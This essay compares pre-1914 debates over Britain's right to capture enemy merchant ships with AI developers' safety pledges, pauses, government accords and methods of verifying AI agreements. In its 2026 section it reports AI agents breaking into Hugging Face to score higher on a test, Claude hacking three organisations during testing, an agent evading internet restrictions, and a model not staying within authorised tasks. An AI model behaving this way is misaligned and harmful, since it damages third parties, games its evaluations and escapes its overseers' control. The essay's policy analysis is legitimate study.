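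A firmer British promise could have weakened the argument that Germany needed battleships to protect its trade. That argument helped the fleet's supporters because it appealed to people who had no interest in world power but worked in factories that used imported cotton. A promise would not, however, have given Germany colonies, raised the standing of its naval officers, or stopped political parties from competing for patriotic voters.

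The London rules could weaken that argument only slightly, because they helped neutral ships carry German imports but left German merchant ships exposed to capture. A Hamburg shipowner who trusted Britain to keep both Declarations would still have expected to lose his ships in a war. Tirpitz's campaign after the seizure of the *Bundesrath* had easily turned such fears into support for a fleet. To remove those fears, Britain would have had to accept the immunity of private property at sea.

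### Loreburn's alternative

Lord Loreburn, the Lord Chancellor from 1905 to 1912, wanted Britain to give up the right of capture. He argued in the *Manchester Guardian* and in a book that Britain would lose little by doing so and would remove one of Germany's reasons for a large fleet.

Charles Roberts, a Liberal MP, made a similar case in the Commons on 1 April 1913 (Hansard, 1913). He said that no country could safely stop building alone, so governments should try to weaken the forces that drove them all. He called the danger to merchant ships "the cheap fuel for the navy leagues of all nations", because supporters of a larger navy in every country argued that it had to protect trade, as they had in Germany when the first Navy Law was before the Reichstag.

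He hoped that an agreement with Germany on this one point would spread goodwill, as a few limited agreements had done between Britain and France. He also suggested starting with the United States, since war with it was so unlikely. An agreement with the Americans would have been easier to negotiate, but Germany would have learned little from it about what Britain would do to a serious enemy.

According to Hansard, Roberts argued in the debate that capture did little harm to a continental enemy, which could use neutral ships or bring goods by rail from five or six neighbouring countries. Part of the enemy's losses might fall on British insurers, who covered foreign shipping. Roberts said that the Spanish fleet had been insured in London within a month or two of the start of Spain's war with the United States, and he thought the policy was still in force when the fleet was sunk.

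If capture was so ineffective, however, German officials had less reason to fear it, and Britain could not gain much German restraint by giving it up. Roberts could answer that even a weak threat may frighten shipowners and help a navy league. His proposal therefore depended more on changing German politics than on changing the military balance.

### Grey's condition

Grey had already considered this exchange. In his instructions for the Hague conference, which Hansard's *Contraband (Eight Of Seizure)* (1909) dates to 12 June 1907, he told the British delegates to oppose immunity but described circumstances in which the government might accept it. Francis Acland, a junior Foreign Office minister, read out the passage during the 1913 debate. Nations would have to be generally willing to cut both their navies and their armies by enough to make aggression difficult and war improbable. It would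 also have to be apparent that an agreement on immunity could bring about these cuts, and that they depended on it. Britain "might feel" then that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Britain had promised only to consider a concession, and only in return for something close to general disarmament. Grey kept to this position in July 1907, when he told the Commons that capture could not be considered apart from blockade and refused to change the instructions (Hansard, 1907). The following February, F. E. Smith, a Conservative member, moved an amendment regretting that the delegates had not been allowed to use immunity to promote arms reductions. According to the cable in Papers Past's *Contraband of War*, Grey replied that he had to judge immunity by existing conditions until the powers agreed on such reductions.

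Acland called this an open door and "practically" an invitation to other governments. Roberts objected that Grey had tied one difficult reform to an even harder one. Roberts would instead have offered to give up capture in return for agreed rules on the related matters of contraband, blockade and floating mines.

Roberts made the stronger argument. Keefer shows that naval limits were workable, because warships took a long time to build and naval attachés could easily check what was under construction. But Grey's instructions also asked for cuts in armies, and Germany had France on one side and Russia on the other. German leaders could reject those terms even if they badly wanted their merchant ships to be safe.

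### What Germany might have done

German conduct is consistent with some interest in immunity. A July 1907 cable in Papers Past's *Peace Conference* reported that Germany was prepared to support immunity if someone proposed a way to make it effective. Germany then voted for it. But Acland told the Commons in 1913 that the German government had given no sign that it was willing to discuss immunity together with arms reductions.

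Percy Alden, another Liberal, thought a patriotic German would say that Germany had to keep building warships to protect its growing trade while Britain refused to discuss the capture of merchant ships. This is an Englishman's guess, and it does not show that the same German would have wanted to stop building if Britain had agreed to discuss it.

Tirpitz wrote that Germany could improve relations with Britain only by becoming a poor agricultural country again or by building a fleet that made any attack on German trade riskier. He could have used the same argument against a British offer of immunity, since Britain could withdraw a promise more easily than it could sink a battle fleet.

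British ministers had publicly given him reasons to doubt such an offer. In February 1908 Grey said that a treaty affecting only belligerents was less reliable in wartime than one that neutrals also had an interest in enforcing. Acland quoted Grey in 1913 and explained that a country might evade immunity without openly breaking it, by delaying ships "under the guise of searching for contraband" until its enemy ran short of food. Acland was worried about British supplies, but Germany could expect Britain to use the same trick. He doubted how far Britain could change its own naval policy even if every power accepted immunity.

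A serious weakness in Loreburn's plan was that immunity would have been harder to enforce than the neutral-flag rule, although it would have answered the German argument about merchant ships more fully. An American shipowner would complain to Washington if Britain took German cotton from his ship, but Britain could take a German ship carrying German cotton without any neutral losing anything.

Britain's best moment to offer immunity was probably 1907, before the Reichstag increased the building rate from three capital ships a year to four. If the offer had persuaded the Reichstag to keep the rate at three, Germany would have approved 12 ships between 1908 and 1911 rather than 16. A larger reduction would have required the Reichstag to undo earlier laws, which the Kaiser, Tirpitz and the Navy League would all have opposed. An offer in 1912 would have had to overcome German anger about Morocco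 as well.

### The case for keeping capture

The naval theorist Julian Corbett made the British case for the right of capture in an essay that Mahan reprinted alongside his own in *Some neglected aspects of war*, by Mahan, Pritchett and Corbett. Corbett held more broadly that navies fight for control of sea communications. A fleet that defeats its enemy but cannot stop enemy merchant ships gains much less from victory, so immunity from capture would have deprived Britain of one of its main ways to press a continental state to make peace. The Spectator said in *Civilisation and War* (1908) that Corbett's article should convince most readers, despite the humanitarian case for immunity and the vast amount of British property at sea.

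Loreburn wanted to relieve German fears about shipping, whereas Mahan thought those fears were useful. Acland's view was similar to Mahan's. He said that the prospect of capture gave merchants and shipowners in every country a strong interest in peace.

Loreburn and Mahan could both have been right. A Hamburg shipowner might oppose a war in which he would lose his merchant ships, and also support building battleships to protect them. Mahan's argument explains why Germany might be slower to start a war, but not why it would build fewer warships in peacetime.

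Acland added that if Britain could not attack an enemy's trade, some politicians would demand a large army so that it could attack on land instead. A war might also drag on if the Royal Navy had to watch a blockaded enemy fleet while the enemy's merchant ships came and went. During that time, an airship or submarine attack might weaken the British fleet long enough for an invasion.

The Spectator (1914) criticised Loreburn for considering only a war between Britain and one other country. If Britain fought beside France and Russia, the enemy would be hemmed in on land, and pressure at sea would matter far more. The reviewer pointed out that the powers had split along the same lines in the Hague vote on immunity. German economic planners were preparing for this war, so immunity was most valuable to Germany in the war where granting it would harm Britain most. Hansard's *capture of private property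 at sea* records that the question was still before the Commons in May 1914, when another member asked for immunity for private property.

### Alliances against sea powers

States can also respond to a threatening power by forming alliances against it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances in Europe with those in the global maritime system over five centuries. They found that states often allied against the strongest power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval and economic power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller. States also formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it.

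Before 1914, Germany never assembled a coalition of naval powers against Britain, and Britain's two oldest rivals at sea, France and Russia, became its partners. We might expect something like this if legal self-restraint made sea powers less frightening.

But Levy and Thompson offer a different explanation, that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A navy also cannot occupy Berlin or Moscow. Both reasons would apply even to a sea power that had never signed a treaty.

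The effect of law would be difficult to separate from these other causes, because Britain's interest in trade also led it to support neutral rights. A sea power that depends more on commerce may threaten its neighbours' territory less and be more willing to sign rules that protect shipping. A weaker territorial threat and support for such rules would then appear together even if the rules reassured nobody. Most of the five centuries also came before the Declarations, since Britain made its first lasting promise in 1856.

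Alliances are an incomplete measure of reassurance. Germany built its fleet without finding a naval ally against Britain, so counting only coalitions would leave out the most serious challenge Britain faced at sea before 1914. A better test would compare leading sea powers with similar strength and aims, only some of which had accepted legal limits, but there have been too few to compare. On the usual count, only Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have been the leading sea power since 1500.

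## What leading AI developers promised, changed and kept

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also promised to restrain themselves. A company that promises to stop work if its systems become too dangerous faces a temptation like Britain's to break that commitment. The promise is easy to keep while the danger is remote, but much harder once a competitor is about to overtake the company.

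We can ask whether these companies believed the promise and whether they slowed down because of it, as we asked of Britain's rivals. In 2026 several companies also stopped work after their systems attacked other organisations' computers. A company might do that whatever it had promised, so stopping is weak evidence of commitment. A promise made in advance is a better test if the company eventually has to give up something significant to keep it.

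### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) described the original as a set of if-then promises. If a model became dangerously capable, for example at helping people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

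Anthropic was trying to constrain itself by pledging to pause, but no court could enforce the pledge and the company could rewrite the policy. It had also warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some observers still treated the pledge as binding, partly because Anthropic employees had described it to them that way.

Anthropic kept part of the promise. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. But it found it could do this at a reasonable cost, so an opportunistic company might have done the same.

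In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the ASL-3 standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees whom a foreign state had compromised, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. This may be right, but the company was deciding both what its promise required and whether it had kept that promise.

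### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the general pledge to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause mainly because of its competitors. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it acted before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the promise.

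Anthropic gave three other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

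The American naval officers who asked their government to withdraw its code in 1903 had reasoned in much the same way.

Anthropic's argument depends on what rivals would do if it paused, and the company has also argued that rivals follow its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices.

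Both claims could be true if rivals copy easy measures and ignore burdensome ones. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, and that some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. It does not claim that any of these companies trained models more slowly.

The new policy still includes some promises to delay, which depend on the state of the competition. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. The last row of the table follows from what Anthropic left out, and does not appear in the policy's appendix on competitors.

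| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at that level have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
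| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic thus kept the promise for cases in which it would lose the least ground by delaying. It is free to continue in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that led it to revise the policy. The appendix on competitors remained in version 3.4, which Anthropic issued in July.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, judged in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later. The commitments had lasted less than two and a half years, which matters to any rival or government deciding how far to rely on such policies.

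### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also required safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level.

OpenAI announced that it might adjust its framework's requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

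Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism at once. It is narrower than Anthropic's change in one way, because a rival must release a dangerous system before OpenAI can invoke the clause. But OpenAI would decide whether most of the conditions were met. An internal group advises on safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. An outsider could directly check only whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change.

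These clauses are also the best public evidence of how far the two companies trust their competitors. Both prepared for a rival that would release dangerous systems without adequate protection. As with the German economic planners, we cannot be sure whether they expected this or were only taking a precaution. Either way, neither was willing to rely on the other's restraint.

### Scores for the White House commitments

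The evidence is more systematic for an earlier set of promises, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 on matters such as security testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

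This method measures disclosure as well as conduct. If there were only four requirements, equally weighted, a company that met all four but published evidence of only three would score 75%, the same as a company that had ignored one. Apple may therefore have done more than its score suggests. The study also found that commitments were often vaguely worded, so a company could score well by meeting the wording without doing much to reduce risk.

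OpenAI's 83% therefore does not mean that it broke 17% of its promises, and we cannot compare it with the finding that allies fail to honour about a quarter of their commitments in war. The study also identified the lack of any system for monitoring the companies as a basic flaw in the arrangement. Two years later, their compliance was still highly uncertain. Because the commitments did not require anyone to slow down, even a perfect score would reveal little about how a company would behave if it had to give up its lead.

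### Stops after something went wrong

The companies slowed down in 2026, but mostly after incidents. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

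OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's report that month, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

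Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

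OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training evaded restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

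A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

| Restraint in 2026 | What came before it | How long it lasted | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The attack, but not the pause |
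| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Claude's attacks on three organisations | Several weeks | Little beyond the company's account |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape from internet restrictions, or earlier probing of government sites | No end date set | Little beyond the company's account |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No new release date set | Whether customers could use the model, but not the test results |

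Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had documented the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research and was investigating the Anthropic incidents by early October. Their work on the attack gave the public an independent account of what had gone wrong at OpenAI, but it did not show how much computing power stood idle during a pause.

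The companies do not seem to have estimated the cost of any of these stops. The training pauses took time in a close race, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably reduced OpenAI's sales as well. The loss was smaller than it might have been because OpenAI still had a new product to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September, according to AFP.

OpenAI came closest to keeping an advance promise when it shelved that model, since it had committed in 2025 not to release models whose serious risks it had not sufficiently reduced. But it did so after a summer of security failures, with the public and regulators watching, and it might have done the same without a Preparedness Framework.

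### Rivals answer a call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to make its models more capable at a slower pace. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a more capable system might repeat the attack on Hugging Face with far worse results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* makes clear that he was not asking companies to halt training. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments, including China's, cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps needed partners.

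Altman replied the same day, saying he agreed. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) quotes him promising "we will do the same" on independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company also builds AI models, wrote that Amodei was right but made no comparable promise in the posts the paper quotes.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company's position on Amodei's proposal for a collective limit is therefore a poor guide to how cautiously it behaves.

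Amodei's motives also came under suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he argued against leaving such power to Amodei. A general slowdown would help whichever company was ahead when it began. Grey had feared that Britain's 1907 contraband proposal would meet similar suspicion. A rule that benefits the leader may still be good, but the leader's offer to accept it is weaker evidence of restraint.

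### What became of the pledge on evaluators

Altman's pledge is a useful test because he made it publicly and in advance, and it matched a rival's specific commitment. Nine weeks later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements did not meet the pledge.

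The terms support him. Amodei had proposed permanent evaluators with access like an employee's, but Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, and each group will see what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

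OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord it signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may well satisfy the accord, and hopes this first phase will lead to something closer to the original pledge.

OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The company denied punishing contact with evaluators. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but one of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

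Their fear matters because employees may be best able to punish a company for breaking its word, as powerful neutrals could punish a navy. Skilled staff can join a competitor, which has good reason to welcome them. In July several OpenAI researchers had signed a petition to slow down AI development. Amodei's own appeal came after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology.

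Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that anyone in this role should have no other significant business with the company they review. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

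By the end of November, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised. He thought the obstacle was partly ordinary commercial secrecy, which makes real access difficult even for a company that means well. Altman's reply had nevertheless led to four outside groups gaining access that they probably would not have had otherwise. According to most of the pre-1914 evidence, that is more than any British promise drew from a rival.

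### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better methods for making it behave as intended.

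The delay was to last at least six weeks. Amodei called that substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half the lead. Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

The loss was probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale on 19 November, so it could afford to wait. An outsider would find it hard to tell a delay for safety from an ordinary delay in a large engineering project.

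Even so, this delay is better evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses, because Anthropic gave up time when no emergency forced it to. It is weaker evidence of commitment, because Anthropic had not promised in advance to delay this model and set the higher standard itself. In signaling theory, the delay counts as a "sunk cost" rather than "tying hands". Anthropic did make one new promise, to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January, and others can watch whether it does so.

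Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could become. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. Their proposal does not oblige OpenAI to postpone any training. Elsewhere, Amodei's ideas for legislation met a "chilly reception", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

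It is hard to credit Anthropic with slowing its rivals. OpenAI first paused training before Amodei's September essay. Its second pause came after the essay, but reports attribute it to the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents. Meta attributed the delay of Muse to its own safety and security concerns. The clearest response to Anthropic's example was OpenAI's partial opening to evaluators, which let outsiders see more of its work but did not require the company to cut back.

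## Could restraint by a leading AI state or developer be checked and believed?

Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026 by its own decision, and could resume work the same way. Governments can make restraint harder to abandon by putting it into a law or an agreement. By December 2026 they had made some commitments of this kind, but none of the main ones limited how capable a system anyone could build.

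### What governments and companies have signed

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). It fills one page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A board committee at each company is to oversee all of this.

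Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). In October Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

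Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of AI developers under state law. A developer cannot end that obligation by announcing a change of mind, as it could with the accord. The state legislature could still repeal the law, and Congress could override it with a federal one.

The European Union's AI Act is the firmest of these commitments. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the EU has also loosened the law quickly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. According to the National Law Review, the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of them had been due to start on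 2 August 2026. The postponement left the main duties on the most capable models in place.

The United States and China have agreed mostly to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next session was due on 27 November,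 according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry referred to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz reported in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

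| Commitment | What it requires | Who can end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Monitoring, audits and board oversight | Any signatory, at once |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Talks and warnings | Either government, at once |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI | A human involved in "major" operations | Either government, possibly without the other noticing |
| Illinois law | Audits | The state by repeal, or Congress by overriding it; either would have to pass a new law |
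| EU AI Act | Risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models, among other duties | The EU's lawmakers; the 2026 postponement took about eight months |

### What Washington and Beijing say about each other

American officials have given little public sign that they rely on Chinese restraint. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. After the Shenzhen summit he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,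 Bessent says* also reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the summit. The new rules covered chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Chinese officials have been warmer in public, but they have mostly described what China wants. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue the dialogue and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and careful management of differences, as ifeng reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump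 told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. None of the Chinese statements shows whether China's leaders expect the United States to hold back.

The most direct claim about Chinese beliefs comes from Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, who on 1 December denied that the United States was pursuing the "strangulation of China" and said he thought the Chinese understood this. He was guessing at another government's beliefs, as Grey was in his letter of 1907, though Grey expected suspicion rather than trust. Colby was speaking about relations in general, and he had good reason to sound hopeful because the two presidents were due to meet again within days. He also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

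A Chinese official could reasonably weigh Colby's words against the new chip restrictions. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described those restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. An American official could likewise weigh China's words against its military plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders could come to depend on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war.

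Gilad Abiri, in a commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two governments to begin by discussing what developers must do before they release a system. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, thought that easier subjects such as farm trade could build mutual trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Signalling theory gives some reason to doubt Chen's view, because China can buy American soybeans whatever it plans to do with AI, so the purchase is weak evidence about its plans. Abiri's subject is more promising because an outsider could check whether a developer had carried out an agreed test.

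### Four ways to check

An agreement to restrain AI development would need a rule that inspectors could apply. Ideally the rule would ban dangerous systems directly, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a ban. The paper therefore considers checking instead that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors would first set aside computers that could not support such a run, such as personal computers, and then check what the rest were doing. This method could miss a dangerous system produced by a small run, and most of the large runs it detected might be harmless.

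Inspectors could begin by counting a country's advanced chips. Large training runs need thousands of these specialised chips, and few companies make them, so sales records would show roughly how many a country has. But the count would have to be very accurate. If a country has two million chips and an agreement forbids training runs on 20,000 or more, inspectors who find 99% of the chips would still miss enough for a forbidden run. Missing one battleship in a fleet of 60 would have been a larger percentage error, but a naval attaché was much less likely to lose track of a battleship than inspectors would be to lose track of 1% of the chips.

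Current records are not that good. In December Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, admitted to a US Senate committee that smugglers may have moved some of its chips, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). American export controls also push China towards making its own chips, which would not appear in Nvidia's records. Bessent said this was why Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip they could legally buy. Because companies can rent computing power across borders, a chip's location does not show who is using it.

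Inspecting data centres would help find what the sales records missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites through the suppliers of other specialised components, news reports and social media. Inspectors could then visit them. At declared sites, security cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for secret rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many smaller sites, each of which would be easier to hide than a single large one.

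Even an inspector standing beside the chips would not know what they were computing. A developer could provide evidence by recording the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector would then repeat the training for a random sample of intervals and check the results against the record. If 5% of the recorded intervals were false and the inspector repeated 50, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This test works only for runs that the developer has declared. It would also expose trade secrets unless the inspector worked on equipment that both sides trusted.

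Outside evaluators can test for things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether a model evades its restrictions or helps with weapons. But they also depend most on the developer's cooperation, because they can test only the models they know about. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements gave four groups some access for this kind of testing, on terms that OpenAI largely controlled. The US and Chinese governments would probably object even more strongly to foreign evaluators testing military systems.

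| Method | What it would reveal | What a cheat could hide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips | How many chips a country has, and where | Smuggled or home-made chips, and who rents them | Records exist but have serious gaps |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and tampering | Small sites that train a model together | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods; no AI agreement allows them |
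| Evidence about training runs | Whether a declared run matches its description | Any run that nobody declared | Mostly research |
| Outside evaluators | What a known model can do and how well its safeguards work | Other models and sensitive findings | In use, with limited access |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers, so that someone who fooled one layer could still be caught by another. But it warns that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested against determined cheats. In 2026 a government that signed an agreement on the scale of AI training could not be sure that the other side was keeping it.

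### Restraint as a costly signal

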